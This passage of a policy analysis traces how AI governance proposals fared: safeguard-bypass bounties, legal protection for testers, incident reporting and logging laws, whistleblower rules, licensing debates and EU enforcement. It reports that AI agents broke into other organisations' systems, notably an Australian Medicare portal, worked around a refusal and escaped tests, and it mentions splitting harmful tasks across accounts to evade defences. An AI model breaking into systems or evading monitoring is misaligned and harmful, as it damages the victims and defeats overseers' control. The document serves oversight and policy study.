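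In 2024, Anthropic started paying invited testers up to $15,000 for general methods of defeating its models' safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. Participants had to sign confidentiality agreements. Instructions for getting weapons advice are kept private with good reason, but the public must then trust the company's account of what testers found. The report had warned that bounties give little assurance without clear rules for handling private submissions.

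The recommendation counts as partly adopted across the industry, since many developers have no such programme and bias bounties remain rare. The influence grade is "independent origin". The verifiable-claims report cites an earlier proposal for bias bounties, although that proposal came from JB Rubinovitz, who also co-wrote the report.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

People who look for flaws without an invitation take more risk, because many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards. They may lose access or face a lawsuit. Some tests also work only if the company doesn't know about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spreading them over several accounts. If the company treated the tester differently, the test would no longer measure its ordinary defences.

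In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who did safety research in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. In October 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt this kind of research from the law against bypassing digital locks. They thought the companies' terms and account suspensions were the main obstacle, and an exemption from copyright law would not remove either.

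The EU code gives some protection to independent evaluators who test models after release. Signatories may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, or punish them for publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, and they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. The protection covers only evaluators the company has given access to, so a researcher it turns away still has to rely on its goodwill.

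## Incident reports, activity logs and whistleblower protection

Outside evaluators usually see a model for a few weeks at most, and often only the company's staff learn what goes wrong at other times. The verifiable-claims report recommended in 2020 that developers share information about AI incidents and that standards bodies write audit trail requirements for safety-critical systems. The frontier-regulation paper proposed legal protection for people who disclose safety-critical information to the authorities, which the malicious-use report had mentioned in 2018.

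### Why companies keep incidents quiet

Brundage and colleagues define an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour that "causes or could cause harm", which includes near misses. A developer mostly loses by publishing its incidents, because it bears the embarrassment while everyone, including competitors who stay silent, benefits from the lesson. If only one company publishes its failures, it may look like the most dangerous one in the industry. Legal liability also deters disclosure, because an injured person's lawyer can use a published account of a failure in court.

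The report proposed making it less risky for companies to share incidents. A neutral third party would sign a confidentiality agreement with each company, collect its incidents and remove the identifying details. The incidents would go into a secure database, which researchers would search for patterns. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator. Anonymity is harder to achieve in frontier AI because there are only a few leading developers, compared with many thousands of pilots, so a detailed account of an incident may be enough to identify the company.

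The extreme-risks paper uses "incident reporting" differently, to mean a process for telling other developers, third parties or regulators about worrying test results, even if nobody has been harmed. The aim is to stop others from training a similarly risky model. Regulators could keep a list of banned training methods and update it after a serious report.

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that sharing test results reveals how capable an unreleased model is, and that a competitor who learns it is behind may neglect safety to catch up. They suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems but describe the training only in outline. For dangerous capabilities, a developer would report only that a model had passed some high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

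In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement partly adopts the proposal, and its influence grade is "timing only". The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has told a rival about a bad test result.

### From a public database to legal duties

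The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, was already building the AI Incident Database when the verifiable-claims report came out. Volunteers and contractors filled the pilot version with cases from public sources. The database opened to the public in November 2020 and listed more than a thousand incidents by 2025. It is useful for studying harms that reached the news, but it can't include incidents that only the developer knows about.

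The law later went further than the report had asked. Brundage and colleagues only hoped that voluntary sharing would eventually inform government requirements. These are the main ones:

| Rule | What the developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
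| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | The authority of the country where the incident happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

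The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
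2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

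Only the fourth kind includes near misses. The amended New York law largely follows California's definitions.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower SB 53 had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own without a user's request. That could have covered the break-in, though OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed whether it demonstrably increased that risk.

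Narrow definitions of a reportable incident can help an office avoid overlooking an important report among thousands of trivial ones, since AI models constantly do unexpected things. But a regulator who hears only about deaths and billion-dollar losses learns little beyond what the press would have reported anyway. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's unfinished tasks, and treats how to triage incident reports as one of the main choices in implementing the law.

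SB 53 addresses the reputational problem. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The state's role is much like that of the neutral intermediary in the verifiable-claims report, except that the intermediary is a government and sharing is compulsory.

These laws partly adopt the report's recommendation. The EU duties have an independent origin, since Article 73's deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days match those in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which predates all four reports. The influence grade for California is "timing only". New York and Illinois had a more immediate model in California's SB 53, which Singer and colleagues credit with inspiring the frameworks in both states.

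The 2023 US order required developers to report safety test results, which is close to what the extreme-risks paper called incident reporting. The order imposed no general duty to report a model that caused harm after release or escaped its controls during training. The closest provision was a health-care programme to track clinical errors and other harm to patients from AI. The order did not require AI developers to keep activity logs, and it gave their employees no new whistleblower protection.

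### Activity logs

Companies can only report incidents they know about, and investigators need records to reconstruct what happened. The verifiable-claims report compared these records, which it called audit trails, to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft. Standards bodies would have to decide how complete the records should be, how much logging could be allowed to slow a system down and how to prevent tampering. The report also recommended making the resulting standards free to read, since many technical standards cost money.

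Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. Both the developer and the organisation using the system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

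These duties do not apply yet. They were to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late. Article 73's reporting duty depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so in practice it probably has to wait too.

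The delay is understandable, because a company can't easily build a compliant log before anyone has settled what it should contain. But the verifiable-claims report had recommended in 2020 that standards bodies start work on this. Adoption is partial and will remain so after 2028, because Article 12 covers systems according to how people use them and does not cover an experimental agent inside a developer's own laboratory. The influence grade is "independent origin" because the European Commission had proposed record-keeping for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper, two months before the report.

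### Protection for employees

If a company keeps its logs to itself and decides that an incident isn't worth reporting, an employee may be the regulator's only source. The frontier-regulation paper mentions whistleblower protection in a single sentence, as one way to inform regulators, and says that other industries already have it. The influence grade for all the laws below is therefore "independent origin".

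Whistleblower protection became a prominent issue in 2024, when the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the extreme-risks paper, had refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice in May. In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

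SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees who report activities by the developer that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who tests models, or an engineer in another department, would have to rely on general employment law.

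The EU protects more people, but only for reporting breaches of the law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive mainly helps people who work in Europe, but most researchers at the leading developers are in the United States.

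Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending federal bill, in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker could complain to the Labor Department, then go to court if it did not decide in time, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Adoption is therefore partial, and there is still no federal whistleblower protection specific to AI.

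### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public interface. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

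The harm was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the portal mostly held aggregate statistics. The government was more troubled by the agent's behaviour and the company's delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

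OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it had started after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

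None of the four rules in the first table would clearly have required a report. The dates below show the deadlines if the breach had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August:

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the code of practice | Probably not | 17 August, under the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Article 73 | No, the agent was not a high-risk system | 27 August |
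| SB 53 | No, the breach caused no injury or catastrophic harm | 27 August |
| RAISE Act | No, the law was not yet in force | 15 August |

Article 55 comes closest to covering the breach, because the code's five-day limit explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But someone would have to argue that reading file names and aggregate statistics was "serious". The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that could reach live government websites was arguably in such conditions, though the exception was written for planned product trials. The breach would not count as deceiving the developer under SB 53 either, because the agent got around Australia's controls and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

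Even if a claim under these laws had succeeded, the report would have gone to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany. None of the four rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose server its model broke into. In this case, that organisation needed the information most urgently, so that it could fix its server. SB 53 would have given little protection to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the Australian government in August, because it covers neither a minor breach of this kind nor disclosures to foreign governments.

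Faster reporting would also have solved only part of the problem. By 12 August, 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed, and every deadline in the table starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has happened. OpenAI evidently had records of what its agent had done, since it later reviewed them, but it did not spot the breach until another incident prompted it to look. A duty to keep logs would therefore have changed little without a duty to monitor them.

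On 22 August, OpenAI proposed that California amend SB 53 to include such a duty. Under the proposal, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, developers would have to monitor models in training and evaluation for attempts to bypass other organisations' security and compromise confidential information. By then OpenAI had known for at least ten days that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal, and it waited another 19 days to tell Australia.

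Australia had no reporting rule of its own. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the breach broke no current law. That is not certain, because the police never investigated, on the grounds that nobody had formally reported a crime. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents.

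On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. The recommendation on incident reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, although press reports presented mandatory reporting as settled. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, so the Medicare breach would qualify without proof of serious harm. HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce the legal risk of reporting. The government has not said how long companies would have to report, or whether the period would start with the incident or with its discovery.

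## Licences and regulators with power to enforce

A safety standard, such as a duty to report incidents, means little if nobody can punish a company for breaking it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore described three ways for a government to make developers comply, from mildest to strictest.

### From voluntary certification to a licence

Under the mildest approach, which is voluntary, a government encourages developers to agree on standards and helps create outside bodies that can certify who follows them. According to the paper, this would also build expertise that stricter regimes could use.

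A government that wants stricter rules can make the standards compulsory and appoint a supervisory authority to enforce them. The authority can demand information, inspect sites and order audits. It can also name offenders publicly, fine them and, in extreme cases, keep them off the market. The paper's example of an extreme case is a company that repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and causes billions of dollars in damage. The paper does not specify which agency should have these powers.

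Under a licence, a developer may not release a model widely until it has shown that the model meets the standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A supervisory authority, by contrast, mostly acts after a company has broken a rule. The paper also considers a second licence, for developing a model at all, because thieves can steal a model before its release and the company's own staff may already be using it. To get one, a developer might need good security, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. The paper compares this to US rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they can fly, and for dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register and accept inspections. It cites two opinion polls in which 52% and 70% favoured government approval of AI systems.

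Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities. Even for those, they wanted governments to have reliable tests and expert staff before requiring licences, since a hasty law could lock in bad requirements.

The paper warns that compliance costs could slow innovation, although it tentatively predicts that the rules would help small companies that build products on other developers' models. It also warns that licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and that the industry could capture the regulator. A government could also abuse its control over AI for narrow political interests, and on this danger the paper mainly asks what checks and balances would be necessary. Its answer to the worry that developers would move abroad is more definite. The rules should apply to any model that people in the country can use.

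### The argument in 2023

The licensing proposal reached the US Senate before the paper came out. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that could license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery instead preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

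The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short legislative framework in September. It proposed that an independent body license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models "such as GPT-4", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could also audit these companies, and people harmed by AI could sue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported licensing at a hearing a few days later.

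The framework, which never became law, was stricter than the frontier-regulation paper in one respect. It covered GPT-4, which was already on sale, while the paper had warned that licensing existing systems could be excessive. The senators had heard Altman's proposal seven weeks before the paper appeared, so the licensing part of their framework did not originate with the paper.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered Altman in June 2023 with the essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2 in 2019, responded to the paper four days after its first version appeared, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The paper thanks him for feedback, so its authors had probably heard some of his objections.

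| Objection | What the paper offers in reply | Does it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Howard: Governments should regulate harmful uses, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is safe | Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a model can leak or cause harm before anyone deploys it | Yes, for harm that starts before release |
| Howard: A few companies would have the full models, while everyone else would get a restricted service | Action against abuse of market dominance, and government support for wide access to low-risk systems | Only partly, because the most powerful models would stay with the licence holders |
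| Narayanan and Kapoor: Training keeps getting cheaper, so licences cannot stop dangerous models from spreading | The scheme relies partly on training staying expensive; if it doesn't, governments may have to regulate uses and strengthen defences | No, it concedes the point |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: If thousands of products rely on a few licensed models, one flaw could affect all of them | None | No |

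More effective licensing makes the last objection more serious, because a strict regulator leaves fewer models for everyone to depend on. A regulator could require licence holders to test for shared flaws, but the paper does not discuss this.

Later events have supported both sides. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in 2026, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during training and tests, when rules on use would have helped little and a release licence would not have applied. A development licence might have prevented the break-ins, but only if a regulator had noticed the weak network controls that the companies' own staff had missed.

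### No licence in the United States or Britain

The 2023 US order required developers to submit reports, but not to get permission before training or releasing a model. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully broke the reporting rule, for example by hiding a training run, faced a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A prison sentence might have worried executives, but the fine would have been trivial for a company spending $100 million on one model.

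Britain did less. A week before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood. The Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments contain no penalties. The Labour Party, which won the July 2024 election, had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Its first legislative programme repeated the plan in vaguer terms, but the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026.

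Neither country has adopted licences, so the adoption grade for both is "none". Britain also lacks the supervisory authority that the paper proposed as a milder option. Its AI Security Institute can test only the models that companies choose to hand over.

### How the EU came to regulate foundation models

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It would have required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with independent experts involved, and to register their models in an EU database. The frontier-regulation paper appeared three weeks later and cites Parliament's planned AI Office as an existing effort to inform regulators, so Parliament did not get its plan from the paper.

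Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish standard information about each model. They would face no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the codes. Like Howard, the three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself.

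They had industrial reasons too. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, would compete with the American developers, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Supporters of binding rules replied that without them, small European companies building products on a model would be held responsible for faults that only the model's developer could fix.

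Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. It included the codes the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties rather than a replacement for them. It also gave the Commission the power to fine developers, starting a year after the duties took effect. President Emmanuel Macron complained days later that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

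The result is a supervisory authority on the paper's scale of strictness. Developers do not need a licence, and the Commission does not approve models before release. Adoption is partial because the rules apply mainly to models on the EU market and may not cover models in testing. The influence grade for supervision and fines is "independent origin" because the Commission's 2021 proposal already included both for other AI systems.

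### The Commission's first months as an enforcer

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

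The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Commission also sent guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model.

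Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each of these requests must include a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can then order changes or take the model off the market.

All the companies answered the August questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

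Virkkunen told Portuguese reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had incomplete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If so, a regulator that relies mainly on questioning companies will miss incidents the companies have not noticed.

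It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as "investigating" both companies and raises the question whether the law applies to models that escape from a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Commission can reply that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that a model that can escape its test environment is evidence of such a risk. A narrow reading of the Act would exclude the stage of development for which Anderljung and colleagues had considered a second licence.

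The Commission was still gathering information in late November. Several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the means to check companies' statements about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

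Virkkunen has suggested a simpler test, that a company should not put a system on the market if it says the system is very dangerous (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). If this became a rule, it would penalise companies for being candid, since they could avoid the restriction by describing their models as harmless.

### Penalties in California and New York

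Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut their models down. An early version would have created a state agency for frontier models, but legislators removed it before the final vote. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law in court.

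After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which he signed that September, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not itself forbid the release of a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act became much weaker in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

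| Law | Maximum penalty for a first violation | Maximum penalty for later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | 30% of that cost |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million | $3 million |

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the penalty for a first violation could have exceeded $10 million. A $1 million fine is unlikely to make a leading developer postpone an important release, but it may have some effect, because a violation proved in court would damage the company's reputation and help anyone who sued it.

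The state laws partly adopt the paper's proposal for compulsory standards with penalties, but they don't provide a specialised regulator that can inspect developers or keep them off the market. The influence grade for the penalties is "independent origin" because fines are an ordinary part of state law.

### What AI companies lobbied for

While some of their employees wrote about enforceable rules, AI companies tried to limit the rules that governments had already drafted. In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if some of its uses might be. On 24 May 2023, eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

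Google opposed a new AI agency in comments to the US Commerce Department in June 2023. It said that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, with NIST providing expertise. Two Google DeepMind employees were co-authors of the frontier-regulation paper, which takes no position on the choice of agency.

Altman wanted licences for models more powerful than those on sale, which was close to the paper's position. But this was convenient for a developer, because the strict rules would apply to future models and not to its current products.

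SB 1047 was a better test, since it covered the next generation of models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the new agency from the bill and to bar the attorney general from suing over poor precautions that had not yet led to a catastrophe. After the legislators accepted many of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

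In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that compulsory government approval before release would be "disastrous". A few months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. OpenAI staff's involvement in the 2023 paper was therefore a poor guide to which bills the company would later support.

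### Washington in 2026

The 2026 US order expressly does not require a licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Ten days after Trump signed it, US export controls nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models on 12 June; the government lifted the controls on 30 June (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Congress wrote the export laws mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and they are a poor substitute for a safety review. The Trump administration had also banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February. The ban does not show that the June restrictions were political, but the paper's concern about abuse also applies to governments without a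 licensing law.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let the Commerce Department block a model only by going to a federal court in Washington. The department would have to convince the court that the model posed an imminent threat of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. No other department could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft differs from a licence mainly in who has the burden of proof. Under a licence, the developer must show that its model meets the standards, and an inconclusive test can delay the release. The draft instead requires the government to show imminent danger, so the release goes ahead if a test is inconclusive. The draft also requires a judge's order, which offers some protection against political abuse, a problem the 2023 paper left largely unresolved.

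The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic had said in June that states should keep their full authority if there is no strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senate negotiators have a draft bill that would grant a similar power and impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

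On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill closest to the paper's strictest option. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect the models before release. The bill would go well beyond the 2023 paper by permanently banning superintelligence and allowing prison sentences of up to 20 years. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

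Some supporters of licensing argue that fines and lawsuits cannot deal with the worst risks. In October, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* pointed out that insurance and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the damage, which is impossible after a large enough catastrophe. Anderljung and colleagues used the same reasoning to limit their proposals to harms too serious to remedy afterwards. The argument justifies checking models for such risks before release, but it doesn't show whether a regulator could recognise a dangerous model in time.

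Congress has passed none of these bills. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among members of Congress, and Trump remained opposed to regulation. Three years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. If a bill is still pending in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes.

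## Research computing, secure hardware and protection of model weights

Even when a regulator orders a developer to answer questions truthfully, someone needs the means to check the answers. Five of the verifiable-claims report's ten recommendations call more for money or engineering than for rules. One, measuring training compute, belongs with compute thresholds. The other four concern computers for academics, secure chips, and tools for interpretability and privacy. The two 2023 papers added protecting model weights.

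### Public computing for academics

By 2020, many AI researchers had left universities for companies, partly because companies had far more computing power. Brundage and colleagues worried that few people without a financial interest would be able to check the industry's claims about its largest models. Academics with enough computing power could train open alternatives to commercial models, or run a model locally and find flaws that remote testing would miss. They could also use AI to search for hidden failures, and repeat a training run to check whether it took as much computation as the developer reported.

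Running a model takes much less computation than training it, so some of these checks are fairly inexpensive. But a tester may have to run a model many times to establish one fact about it. The report recommended that governments pay for the computing time, because companies' donations of it rise and fall with their profits.

The report credits several earlier advocates of public computing for AI research, including John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who were campaigning for a national research cloud. Congress's annual defence bill, which took effect on 1 January 2021, set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and Li became a member. In January 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

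Section 5.2 of the 2023 US order gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, 90 days to start a pilot. NSF launched it in January 2024, mostly with existing government-funded supercomputers and company contributions. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, so the pilot relied partly on the kind of donation that the 2020 report described as unreliable. Two of these partners develop models that academics might want to scrutinise.

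Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny founded, estimated the pilot's capacity as of April 2024. The table compares it with computers elsewhere:

| Computers | Approximate size, in Nvidia H100s or similar chips |
|---|---|
| All the initial NAIRR resources | 5,000 |
| The same resources without the Summit supercomputer | 600 |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer (2025) | 5,400 |
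| One of Meta's training clusters (March 2024) | 24,600 |
| Meta's planned total for the end of 2024 | Over 350,000 |

Summit provided 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close in October 2024. Other computers joined the pilot later, so the second row understates what researchers could use after that. The first row assumes that AI projects could use the machines all year, but they shared them with climate modellers and other scientists. CSET estimated that AI projects were allocated about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek used roughly that much to train one model, DeepSeek-V3, while the pilot divided it among many projects.

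This is enough for useful experiments on small and medium-sized models, especially for researchers whose universities have little equipment, but not enough to repeat a leading company's training run. Even with more chips, academics could not run a local copy of a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

Some projects fit the 2020 report's aims. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one that examines how large language models process information internally, and another that found ways to make AI coding assistants secretly insert malicious code. But its other examples include identifying farm pests and planning cancer treatment, and NSF justifies the programme mainly by its benefits for innovation, training and American competitiveness.

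#### From pilot to permanent programme

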